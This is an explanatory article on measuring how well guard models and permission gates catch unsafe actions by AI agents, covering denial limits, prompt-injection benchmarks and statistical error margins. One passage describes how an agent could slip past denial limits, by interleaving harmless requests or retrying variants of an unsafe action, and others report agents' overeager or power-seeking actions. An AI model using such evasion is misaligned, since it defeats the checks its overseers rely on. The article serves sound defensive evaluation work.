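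Sun and colleagues' system, TRIAD, can let a plan proceed, refuse it, or send it back with advice on how to remove the harmful part. The guard checks each revised plan, up to a limit on attempts. They tested TRIAD with two guard models, TS-Guard and their own Tri-Guard, using an agent based on Qwen3-32B and attacks placed in the user's request. Judged by attack success alone, TS-Guard was slightly better, at 9.8% compared with 11.6% for Tri-Guard, but the agent completed only 1.3% of legitimate tasks with TS-Guard and 60.8% with Tri-Guard.

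OpenAI has measured recovery in real use. Trębacz and colleagues report that after Auto-review denies an action, Codex continues and finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. They don't say how they judged a solution acceptable, or how many of the denials were correct. Finding a safer route after a correct denial avoids harm and still completes the work, but finding a new route after a false positive only makes up for an unnecessary interruption. The finding supports the claim that many false blocks cause little disruption, although Codex may have failed to recover from nearly half of the denials.

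Some systems bring in a person only after the agent has failed to recover. In one such design, tested in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a guard returns corrective feedback, such as a note that a required parameter is missing, and the agent can retry a set number of times. If the retries fail, the guard blocks the call permanently and sends a person the full history of the episode.

According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex users can also approve the exact action that was denied for one retry. Auto-review still checks the retry and takes the approval into account, but it can deny the action again if the policy doesn't allow users to override that kind of denial.

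A live test needs a rule for what happens when the system asks the user for a decision. The evaluator could count the task as unfinished, have a person answer, or simulate the answer. A simulated user who always decides correctly would make the system look safer than it is, given how many dangerous commands the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved.

### Limits on repeated denials

Anthropic describes auto mode's limit of 3 consecutive or 20 total denials as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after 3 consecutive denials or 10 within the last 50 reviews. Any review that doesn't end in a denial resets the consecutive count.

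False blocks can trigger these limits too. Consider a session with 500 safe actions and a false-positive rate of 0.4%, which gives an average of 2 false blocks. A false block leads to three in a row only if the gate also blocks the next two actions. If errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.004 × 0.004, so the expected number of times it happens in a session is:

2 × 0.004 × 0.004 = 0.00003

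That is about once in 30,000 sessions. But errors are rarely independent when an agent retries a blocked command. Suppose each block raises the chance of blocking the next attempt to 30%. This figure is an assumption, chosen for illustration. The expected number becomes:

2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.18

About one session in six would then reach the limit. This result depends heavily on the assumed 30%, since the expected number would be 0.02 at 10% and 0.5 at 50%. Replay can estimate the 0.4% but not the 30%, because the recording doesn't contain the retries. The limit of 20 hardly matters in a session this short, which would average only about 3 false blocks even with the 30% assumption.

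Retries also give a gate more chances to miss an unsafe action. Suppose an agent tries different versions of an unsafe action and the gate has an independent 83% chance of catching each one. The chance that it blocks all of the first three is 0.83³, or 57%. In the other 43% of cases, an unsafe action runs before the agent reaches the limit, compared with 17% if the agent tried only once. If the gate instead misses either all the versions or none, the figure stays at 17%.

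An agent can also avoid the limit on consecutive denials by mixing harmless requests with unsafe ones. If every other request to Auto-review were harmless and approved, Codex would interrupt the turn only at the tenth denial. OpenAI's instruction not to seek a workaround should make agents less likely to do this, but only live runs can measure how often they obey it.

### StepGuard on fixed examples and in live runs

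In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small guard model and tested it on fixed examples and in live runs. On the fixed examples, its average accuracy was 84.8% for single actions and 83.0% for complete episodes. For the live runs, they used one agent, based on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with and without the guard. When the guard blocked a call, the agent received a message prompting it to reflect, but not the guard's reasoning. The tasks came from AgentDojo and from AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks that require more replanning.

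| Benchmark | Attack success, no guard | Attack success, StepGuard | Tasks completed, no guard | Tasks completed, StepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 25.1% | 1.2% | 89.7% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn | 21.2% | 9.3% | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Mean | 23.2% | 5.3% | 81.5% | 78.7% |

Mean attack success fell by 17.9 percentage points, a relative reduction of 77.3%, and mean task completion fell by 2.8 percentage points. The relative figure shouldn't be compared directly with the drop in task completion.

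The averages also combine two quite different results. On AgentDojo, StepGuard stopped nearly all successful attacks with no apparent loss in task completion. On AgentDyn, it stopped just over half, and task completion fell by 6.6 points. The averages exclude a third benchmark, AgentHarm, where StepGuard reduced a score for malicious behavior from 22.8 to 3.4, but the completion rate for harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%. Across all three benchmarks, task completion fell by an average of 7.9 points.

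On AgentDojo, the guards that were more accurate on recorded actions also let fewer attacks succeed in live runs. StepGuard had 95.7% accuracy and a 1.2% attack success rate, followed by TS-Guard with 91.7% and 6.2%, an untrained Qwen3-4B with 86.6% and 12.3%, and ShieldAgent-THU with 65.2% and 18.1%. Task completion followed a different order and was highest with Qwen3-4B, at 93.0%.

Small differences on fixed examples can become larger ones in live runs. Zheng and colleagues compared StepGuard with a version trained using a standard method. StepGuard's accuracy on fixed examples was only 0.7 points higher, but its live task completion was 5.4 points higher on AgentDojo and 6.7 points higher on AgentDyn. Attack success was 0.3 points higher on each. StepGuard made fewer false blocks on the fixed examples. An agent can meet several false blocks in one task, so a modest reduction could plausibly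 raise task completion this much.

The researchers also read all 575 of StepGuard's errors on the fixed tests, 307 false positives and 268 misses. These include verdicts on complete episodes, so they aren't counts of actions blocked or allowed in live runs.

| False positives | Count | Misses | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless use of a sensitive tool | 134 | Malicious intent not recognized | 53 |
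| Suspicious context that the agent handled safely | 79 | Tool misunderstood or used maliciously | 47 |
| Poor workflow mistaken for danger | 64 | Authorization or privacy violation | 47 |
| Other | 30 | Harm spread over several steps | 47 |
| | | Injection that depends on context | 44 |
| | | Harmful misinformation or content | 18 |
| | | Other | 12 |

The first two causes account for 213 of the 307 false positives, or 69%. Both could easily persist after a block. If the task requires a sensitive tool, the agent will probably propose it again, and suspicious text stays in the history that the guard reads. It is therefore unrealistic to assume that errors on retries are independent, although the breakdown can't show how often a second block would follow.

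### Guards that only stop an episode

If a block always ends the episode, the agent takes no later actions that could differ from the recording. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) use this argument in *SafeMCP* to justify testing some guards by replay and others live. Their guard, also called SafeMCP, predicts the result of each tool call, blocks dangerous calls and removes risky tools from the agent's options for the next step. It therefore changes what the agent does even when it blocks nothing.

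Wang and colleagues first ran the agent without a guard on 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools. They then replayed these episodes through the guards that only stop an episode. They ran SafeMCP and RL-Guard live; RL-Guard makes the agent propose a new action after a violation. They ran every guard live on the other two benchmarks, AgentHarm and PowerSeeking Bench.

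Until the first block, a guard that only stops episodes has no effect on the agent, so the recording and a live run are the same up to that point. This assumes that the agent doesn't know about the guard, since an agent that expects review might behave differently from the start. It also assumes that a block ends the episode, which isn't normally the case in auto mode or Codex.

The score must also account for when the block came. *SafeMCP*'s safety formula subtracts only the unsafe episodes that the guard never flagged, so a flag after the harm still earns credit, as it does under the any-flag rule. Suppose 20 of 100 recorded episodes are unsafe, and a guard flags 10 of them before the harm and 5 afterwards. The formula gives a safety rate of 95%, but harm would occur in 10 episodes, so the rate should be 90%. Evaluators can calculate the correct rate from a replay if they mark when the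 harm occurs.

The replayed guards all judged the same episodes, while the live guards, SafeMCP and RL-Guard, each produced new ones. The agent and the simulated tools could behave differently by chance in those new episodes, which also makes it harder to compare replayed guards with live ones. With GPT-4o as the agent, SafeMCP's safety rate was 0.99 and the best replayed guard's was 0.81. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but smaller gaps are harder to interpret.

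Wang and colleagues also removed the hints that RL-Guard normally gives the agent, so that no baseline could influence the agent's reasoning. This makes the guards more alike, but the result doesn't apply to RL-Guard as its developers designed it. *ToolSafe*'s comparison of full and minimal feedback suggests that removing the hints could have made a large difference.

### Separating the gate from the agent

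A live attack succeeds only if the agent attempts it and the gate allows it, so the attack success rate measures the agent and the gate together. A system with a much worse gate can therefore have a lower attack success rate. Suppose one agent would carry out 2% of attacks without a gate, and its gate stops half of those, so 1% succeed. Another agent would carry out 50% without a gate, and its gate stops 96% of those, so 2% succeed.

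To separate the two effects, an evaluator has to run the same agent on the same tasks without the gate. The results for two guards on AgentDojo show how much this baseline can vary:

| Agent | No guard | ShieldAgent-THU | TS-Guard | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | 1.4% | 1.2% | *ToolSafe* |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17.6% | 0.9% | 1.8% | *ToolSafe* |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 25.1% | 18.1% | 6.2% | Zheng and colleagues |

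ShieldAgent-THU cut attack success by 98% and 95% with the first two agents but by only 28% with the third. Its recall on *ToolSafe*'s recorded AgentDojo actions was 97.2%, which fits the first two results but not the third. Both the agents and the feedback differed, since *ToolSafe* passed the guard's output to the agent while Zheng and colleagues withheld its reasoning. The table doesn't establish which difference was responsible. Comparing gates requires the same agent, feedback and tasks, as well as a baseline without the gate.

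A guard's relative effect can also change when only the agent changes. Sun and colleagues tested Tri-Guard with four agents against instructions planted in tool outputs. Attack success fell from 99.5% to 6.1% with Qwen3-32B and from 27.4% to 11.4% with GPT-5.1. Of the four agents, GPT-5.1 had the lowest attack success rate without the guard but the highest with it. One possible reason is that attacks that succeed against a safer agent are subtler, so the guard misses more of them too.

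A very safe agent may leave a gate with almost nothing to stop. Wang and colleagues added Gemini-2.0-Flash to their tests on PowerSeeking Bench because GPT-4o often avoided the behavior the benchmark was meant to provoke. The Claude models in Trajectory Labs' injection test resisted nearly every attack even with permission checks off. To measure a gate's recall with such an agent, an evaluator has to write unsafe actions or take them from other agents, then test the gate on those fixed actions.

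## Error margins when unsafe examples are few

Evaluators who write unsafe actions, or collect them from real accidents, often end up with only a few dozen. Measured recall then depends heavily on chance, no matter how many safe actions the test contains.

Suppose someone labels all 100,000 actions in the running example and finds that the gate caught 83 of the 100 unsafe ones. With another 100 unsafe actions of the same kind, it might easily have caught 78 or 88. The 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 74% to 89%. The interval for the false-positive rate, which is computed from 99,900 safe actions, runs from 0.36% to 0.44%. Labeling a million more safe actions would narrow only the false-positive interval, because recall is computed from unsafe actions alone.

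A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. It accounts for chance in which actions were sampled, but not for wrong labels or a sample that differs systematically from real use.

### The Wilson interval

The textbook interval for a rate *p* measured on *n* examples is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where the square root is the standard error, which measures how much the rate varies by chance. For the roughly 9 misses among Anthropic's 52 overeager actions, the interval is 7% to 28%. The formula is weak because it calculates the standard error from the observed miss rate, which may be far from the true rate.

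Wilson (1927), in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*, avoided this problem. The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error calculated from the possible true rate. With *z* = 1.96, its two ends are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

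For 9 misses in 52, the interval is 9% to 30%, so the gate in the running example might miss from 9 to 30 of the 100 unsafe actions. For 40 false blocks in 10,000 ordinary calls, the interval is 0.29% to 0.54%.

These ranges make precision uncertain too. If one action in 1,000 is unsafe, precision is 11% at the least favorable ends of both intervals and 24% at the most favorable ends, compared with the 17% calculated earlier. Most of that spread comes from the false-positive rate, even though its interval looks narrow.

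Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated evaluations with known true scores. They drew 100 true scores and generated 200 datasets for each score at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 items. The textbook 95% interval, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, contained the true score only 92.5% of the time even with 100 items. The Wilson interval did well at every size, as did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all true scores as equally likely. For 9 misses in 52, the Bayesian interval is almost identical to Wilson's.

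Miller (2024) recommends the textbook formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, mostly with evaluations of thousands of questions in mind. Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works at that size. Sets of unsafe actions are rarely that large, and the Wilson interval is just as easy to compute, so there is little reason to use the textbook formula for recall.

### Tuning on the test set

When a developer designs a gate on the same examples used to measure it, the measured miss rate tends to be too low, and no confidence interval corrects for that. Suppose a developer tries ten versions of a gate on 52 unsafe actions and keeps the best. If every version has a true miss rate of 20% and their errors are independent, the best will miss only about 6 of the 52 on average, or 12%. The 8-point improvement is luck and will disappear on new actions. Real versions of one gate tend to make the same mistakes,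 which makes the effect smaller.

The 95% confidence interval of 9% to 30% assumes that the developers had never seen the sample. Anthropic used the sample's 52 actions to help design auto mode, so the true miss rate could more easily be above 30% than the 95% confidence level implies.

The first stage's published miss rate of 6.6% may be an average over several runs, because it does not correspond to a whole number of misses among the 52 actions. Repeated runs add no new actions, so the interval would still be about as wide as for three or four misses, or roughly 2% to 18%.

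Parallax, a security design for AI agents, is a clearer case of tuning on the test. It separates the model that proposes actions from the software that checks and runs them. In *PARALLAX*, Fokou (2026) sent 280 harmful tool calls straight to the checking software, as if an attacker already controlled the agent. The default configuration blocked 277 (98.9%).

The first version of the rules did worse, and testing exposed gaps such as unprotected credential files and system paths. Fokou closed these gaps with new rules, added 17 patterns for dangerous shell commands, and reported results for the improved version. Fixing known gaps is a sensible way to build a gate, and Fokou calls it the normal lifecycle of a security policy. But the 98.9% mainly shows that the fixes worked. An interval of 0.4% to 3.1% for the miss rate would be valid only if the test attacks had not been used to write the rules.

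The remedy is to keep some examples away from the developers, as Apollo Research did when it retested auto mode. Even with small sets, the loss of precision is modest. If Anthropic had tuned on 26 of its actions and found 4 misses among the other 26, the interval would have been 6% to 34%, which is only a little wider than 9% to 30% and free of the bias.

### When a test finds no errors

Parallax's default configuration also blocked none of 50 legitimate actions, which Fokou reports as a false-positive rate of 0%. The textbook formula gives a confidence interval from 0% to 0% here, but a test of 50 actions can't establish that the gate never blocks a legitimate one.

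A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be without making 50 correct verdicts in a row implausible. If the gate wrongly blocks a share *p* of safe actions, it allows all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For *n* = 50, the exact one-sided 95% limit is 5.8%, and the approximation gives 6%. The upper end of the two-sided 95% Wilson interval is 7.1%.

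Medical researchers call the shortcut the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it when reading about an operation that has had no complications so far. Their paper credits the formula to Hanley and recommends it for samples of more than 30. An article on drug safety, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and describes its origin as unknown. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends the exact expression because it works at any confidence level.

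A limit of 6% on the false-positive rate is consistent with gates that perform very differently. In an episode with 100 safe actions, a gate with a 0.4% rate has a one-in-three chance of at least one false block, while a gate with a 6% rate would make about six. Parallax's test can't reliably separate low rates from higher ones, because a gate with a 0.4% rate would pass it 82% of the time and a gate with a 4% rate would still pass 13% of the time.

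Parallax's own results suggest that its true rate of false blocks is above zero. A stricter configuration blocked 18 of the same 50 actions. A text classifier that the default configuration skips for seven types of action caused 14 of these blocks. The other 4 came from a language model, on commands that it checks in the same way in both configurations. Fokou attributes the different results to randomness in that model. The same check made 4 false blocks in one run and none in the other, an average of 4% of the 50 actions.

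But the upper limit is not a good estimate of the rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% limits to be conservative may backfire when people base later decisions on them. A developer who assumed a 6% false-positive rate might reject a gate that almost never interrupts anyone, and leave users with no gate. The paper recommends a Bayesian analysis that starts from a prior and uses the whole range of plausible rates after the test. The prior is a statement of which rates seemed plausible before the test.

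The estimate then depends heavily on the choice of prior. After 0 false blocks in 50, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an average estimate of 1.9%. The Jeffreys prior, another common "neutral" choice, gives 1.0%. A developer who expected a rate of about 0.4% from experience with similar gates, and gave that experience the weight of 250 actions, would get 0.33%. That last estimate comes almost entirely from the developer's assumption. For a published result, the count and the upper limit are more useful than any of these estimates because readers can add their own assumptions.

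To show with 95% confidence that a gate misses fewer than 1% of unsafe actions, an evaluator needs about 300 independent unsafe examples, and the gate must catch all of them. If it misses one, the evaluator needs about 470 examples.

### Repeated and related examples

All of these formulas assume independent examples. In the injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, three Claude models in auto mode each faced 720 attack attempts, and none succeeded. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/720, or 0.4%, on each model's attack success rate. But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If a scenario's attack always succeeds or always fails against a given model, the nine repeat runs add no information. The test then contains 72 independent results per model, and the upper limit is about 4%.

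The truth lies somewhere between the two, depending on how similar the runs of one scenario are. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this. It is 0 if runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if they always agree. With *m* runs per scenario, clustering multiplies the variance of the result by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative.

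| ρ | Design effect | Effective attempts | Approximate upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 10 | 72 | 4.2% |

The auto mode results can't show which row is right, because all 720 outcomes were the same. Scenario-by-scenario results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would give some idea. The model's 5.83% attack success rate with Auto-review corresponds to 42 successes in 720 attempts. The interval would be 4% to 8% if the attempts were independent, but 2% to 14% if the runs were perfectly correlated.

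Even the 0.4% limit would be weak evidence that auto mode itself stops attacks, because attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average with permission checks off. If that average covers the same three models, it corresponds to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. A gate that did nothing would then have about a 13% chance of showing no successful attacks across all three models, and about a 50% chance for any one of them. The result also applies only to attacks like these. Trajectory Labs optimized them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so an attacker who could practice on the current system might do better.

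Miller warns against pooling repeated answers to the same question as if they were separate questions. The evaluator should average the runs of each scenario and calculate the standard error from those averages. Repetition removes some of the noise from a model's randomness. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, asking each one twice cuts the variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. More repeats can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test.

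Different actions can also be related if they come from the same episode or template. Miller handles this with clustered standard errors. For each cluster of related actions, the evaluator subtracts the overall average from each result, adds up the differences and squares the sum. The evaluator then adds the squares from all clusters, divides by the square of the total number of results and takes the square root to get the clustered standard error.

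In the earlier test with ten unsafe episodes, the gate blocked one unsafe action in each of nine episodes and allowed 41 deletions in the tenth. Pooled recall is 9/50, or 18%. The standard error is 5 percentage points if the 50 actions are treated as independent, and 16 if they are clustered by episode. Even the larger figure is rough, because one episode contains 41 of the 50 actions.

An evaluator can't estimate the correction for clustering from the number of clusters alone. In Miller's tests with Anthropic models on two reading benchmarks, clustering raised the standard error by a factor of 3.05 on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but only by a factor of 1.10 on RACE-H.

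Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the same effect on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of a school mathematics problem from each template. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only 10. Intervals that ignored the templates were about as wide in both cases, and with 10 templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time instead of 95%.

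Synthetic unsafe actions could also be correlated, which would widen the interval. If Anthropic's 1,000 exfiltration attempts were independent, the interval for the 5.7% miss rate would be 4.4% to 7.3%. If they were instead 20 variants of each of 50 ideas, with a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 between variants of the same idea, the design effect would be 10.5 and the interval would be roughly 2% to 12%.

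The bootstrap, a common alternative to a formula, estimates chance variation by resampling the data. For clustered data, the evaluator draws whole scenarios at random, with all their results, until the new sample has as many scenarios as the original. The same scenario can be drawn more than once, and it counts each time. The evaluator repeats this thousands of times, recalculating the score for each new sample, and the middle 95% of those scores forms the interval.

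Resampling by cluster works poorly when there are few clusters, because the data then contain little information about how much clusters differ. In Qiu's tests, intervals from resampling by template contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, but only 85% with 10. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks from 12 code repositories, the intervals contained the true score 53% of the time when 40 tasks came from two repositories, and never when they came from one. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors also fail on small datasets, and that only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave reliable intervals.

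Qiu estimates ρ from other data, such as earlier systems' results on the same benchmark, and widens the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage for single-attempt scores back to 93–98%. An evaluator could do the same for a gate, using results from older versions. But ρ varied considerably between systems on the same tasks, so a value taken from another system is only a rough guide.

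### Paired comparisons

When two gates judge the same actions, the evaluator can compare them using only the actions on which they disagree. This often reveals a difference that the evaluator would miss by comparing the gates' separate intervals.

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands has this form, with auto mode and a human tester judging each of 1,053 commands. The published figures are enough to fill in the whole table:

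| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Auto mode allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

McNemar's test is the standard method for such a table. If auto mode and the testers were equally good at stopping these commands, each of the 806 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, so about 403 would favor each side. Writing *b* and *c* for the two kinds of disagreement, the test statistic is:

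(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (800 − 6)² / 806 ≈ 782

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The difference in the share of commands stopped is 75 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 73 to 78, so chance doesn't explain the result.

The experiment's conditions limit what it shows far more than chance does. The testers had no code of their own at stake, which may have made them less careful than usual. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. The data can't separate these effects, so it isn't clear whether developers would do better or worse in their own projects.

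Anthropic also doesn't state how many different commands it used. If the 1,053 examples were independent, the interval for auto mode's recall would be 87% to 91%. But if there were only 20 distinct commands, each shown to about 50 testers, and auto mode always treated a given command the same way, the evidence would be closer to 18 successes out of 20, and the interval would widen to 70% to 97%. Auto mode would still rank above the testers, because even 70% is far above their 13.6%, but the 89% estimate would be much less certain.

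The planted commands may also have been easier for auto mode to catch than real accidents. Most of its misses on the 52 overeager actions involved a remark that resembled consent, and a dangerous command swapped into an unrelated prompt would seldom come with such a remark. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure false blocks.

In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang and colleagues report a closer result for two versions of a guard tested on 535 unsafe episodes. The version trained with a fixed list of attack strategies missed 58, and the version trained with a growing list missed 44. If the versions had been tested on separate sets of episodes, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. But they were tested on the same episodes, and the second version caught 15 that the first missed and missed only one that the first caught. If both outcomes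 were equally likely, a split at least this lopsided would occur about once in 2,000 tests.

The episodes came from 171 scenarios, so Shang and colleagues also resampled by scenario. The interval for the change in the miss rate was −4.2 to −1.2 percentage points, almost the same as when they resampled individual episodes. The improvement was spread over 14 scenarios, with one getting worse, so it did not come from a single scenario.

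In safe episodes, the second version corrected one false block and introduced five. A split that uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time, so the increase in false blocks could be noise. On a smaller test with unfamiliar scenarios, the second version corrected two misses and introduced none, which is too little evidence to draw a conclusion.

Shang and colleagues trained each of the two guards only once, and they note that their intervals don't cover how much the results would vary if they repeated the training. There is therefore strong evidence that one guard is better than the other on this kind of episode under this blocking rule, but weaker evidence that the growing list is the better way to train guards.

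Some comparisons can't be assessed because the counts are missing. Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode, but didn't report how many sessions there were. With 1,000 independent sessions in each group, the interval for the difference would be about 2 to 6 percentage points. With 100 in each, it would be about −2 to 10, which includes zero.

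*evalci* (2026), a Python library, calculates paired and clustered intervals from a table with one row per item. Publishing such a table lets others calculate these intervals, which they can't do from two overall percentages alone.

### Planning the size of a test

An evaluator can choose the number of unsafe examples before collecting them. To estimate a recall of *r* to within a margin of *d* on either side, with 95% confidence, the approximate number is:

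*n* = 1.96² × *r*(1 − *r*) / *d*²

| Expected recall | Margin of 10 points | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35 | 139 | 865 |
| 83% | 55 | 217 | 1,356 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many examples. Anthropic's 52 actions give a margin of about 10 points, with an interval of 9% to 30%. Measuring a recall of 90% to within 5 points takes 139 unsafe actions. If one action in 1,000 is unsafe, a random sample would need roughly 140,000 actions to contain that many, so evaluators usually collect unsafe actions separately.

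Comparing two gates takes more examples than measuring one. The evaluator has to choose the test's power, the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. For miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ measured on separate sets of actions, with 80% power and a 5% significance level, each gate needs about:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Distinguishing a 17% miss rate from a 10% one takes about 370 unsafe examples per gate, or 740 in total. With only 52 per gate, the test would reliably detect an improvement over a 17% miss rate only if the better gate missed about 1% or lower. Most differences between published miss rates for action gates would be too small for a test of that size to detect reliably.

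Testing both gates on the same actions reduces the number of examples needed. If the better gate corrects the other's misses in 9% of cases and introduces new misses in 2%, the difference is still 7 points, but about 175 examples are enough to test both gates. If the gates' errors were unrelated, about 375 would be needed, still half the total for separate samples. Miller gives a more general formula for paired tests and estimates that detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes about 970 questions, under assumptions Miller calls fictional but reasonable.

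All these numbers refer to independent examples. If unsafe actions come in groups of four from the same episode and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, so an evaluator who needs 140 independent examples has to collect about 350 actions from 88 episodes. Adding more actions from the same episodes would help little. In Qiu's mathematics test, doubling the number of problems per template from 5 to 10 lowered the standard deviation by only about 2%. An evaluator with a fixed budget should usually spend it on new scenarios before further variants or repeated runs.

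## Estimating misses in real use

A larger test set gives a more precise miss rate for the kind of actions in the test. A team running a gate also wants to know how many unsafe actions it allows in everyday work. This is much harder to measure because people mostly review blocked actions, which interrupt the agent and leave a record. An unsafe action that the gate misses looks like any other allowed action unless someone notices the damage.

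Suppose a team reviews all 483 blocks in the running example and none of the 99,517 allowed actions. It finds 83 unsafe actions, so precision is 17%. Recall calculated from the reviewed actions alone is 100%, because the gate blocked every unsafe action the team knows about. If users then report 3 of the 17 misses, calculated recall drops to 83/86, or 97%, which is still above the true recall of 83%.

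### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors usually order a biopsy or another definitive test only after an abnormal screening result, so they rarely find out which patients with normal results were ill.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example of 500 patients scanned for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%.

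The standard correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983, scales each group up to its full size. If 50 of 75 biopsies after abnormal scans found cancer, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans have it. If 5 of 40 did after normal scans, about 50 of those 400 patients have it. Corrected recall is therefore 67/117, or 57%. For a gate, the formula is:

recall = (*N*_B × *u*_B) / (*N*_B × *u*_B + *N*_A × *u*_A)

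Here *N*_B and *N*_A are the numbers of blocked and allowed actions, and *u*_B and *u*_A are the shares of reviewed actions in each group that are unsafe.

The correction assumes that only the classifier's decision affects which actions get checked. Under the same assumption, precision is unbiased even without a correction, as de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*. Random samples of blocked and allowed actions meet this assumption, but user complaints don't, because people report the misses whose damage they saw. Scaling up those complaints would give a meaningless number.

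A team might instead review blocks carefully and treat an allowed action as safe if nobody complains. De Groot and colleagues call the resulting error differential verification bias. Their example is an elbow fracture test, where patients who tested positive were to have an X-ray and the others a follow-up phone call. Some patients who tested negative had X-rays anyway. An estimate based on X-rays alone put the reliability of a negative result below both the desired 97% and the figure reported in the original study. Waiting for complaints is probably a weaker check than that phone call, since nobody asks the user anything.

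### A random audit of allowed actions

Reviewing blocked actions more thoroughly can't establish how many unsafe actions the classifier allowed. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves the equivalent result for filters that select items for review, such as documents in a lawsuit. The selected items correspond to blocked actions, and the excluded ones to allowed actions. Whatever labels reviewers give the selected items, every excluded item could still be relevant, so ruling that out requires labels from the excluded items.

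So the team has to sample allowed actions. With 17 misses among 99,517 actions, a random sample of 1,000 will contain 0.17 misses on average, and about 84% of the time it will contain none.

Finding no unsafe actions in a sample of 1,000 allowed actions is only weak evidence that the classifier misses few. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of allowed actions could still be unsafe, or about 300 misses. Recall could then be as low as 83/381, or 22%, and the base rate could be almost four times the assumed 0.1%.

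If the audit finds one miss, the Begg and Greenes correction counts it as about 100 misses, and estimated recall falls from 100% to 45%. No possible audit result gives an estimate near the true recall of 83%. Cronin and Vickers describe the same instability in their cancer example, where corrected recall is 100% with no missed cancers among the 40 biopsies, 87% with one and 77% with two. They also recalculated a published study of a cervical cancer test that had reported 100% recall after correction. One missed case would have reduced that estimate to 70%.

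A larger audit tightens the limit on possible misses, but slowly. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that the number of labels needed to rule out *m* misses among *N* allowed actions grows in proportion to *N*/*m*, even if the auditor uses earlier labels to decide what to check next. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 70%, the team would have to rule out more than about 36 misses. To do that, they would have to label about 8,400 randomly chosen actions and find no misses. The gate in the running example has a recall above 70%, but it would pass this audit only about 22% of the time, because a sample that large would usually include at least one of its 17 misses.

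Reviewers also overlook problems. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), a study of an agent that takes food and drink orders, two people independently checked the same 80 conversations for defects. One flagged 15 and the other flagged 9, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reviewer had missed a real defect. A team that has only one reviewer check each action would probably undercount misses.

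### Sampling where misses are likelier

A gate's own records can suggest where to look. In auto mode, some allowed actions passed the first stage immediately, while others were flagged by the first stage and released by the second. Applying Anthropic's published stage rates to the running example gives:

| Allowed actions | Number | Misses | Misses per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by stage 1, released by stage 2 | 8,100 | 10.4 | 12.8 |
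| Never flagged | 91,400 | 6.6 | 0.7 |

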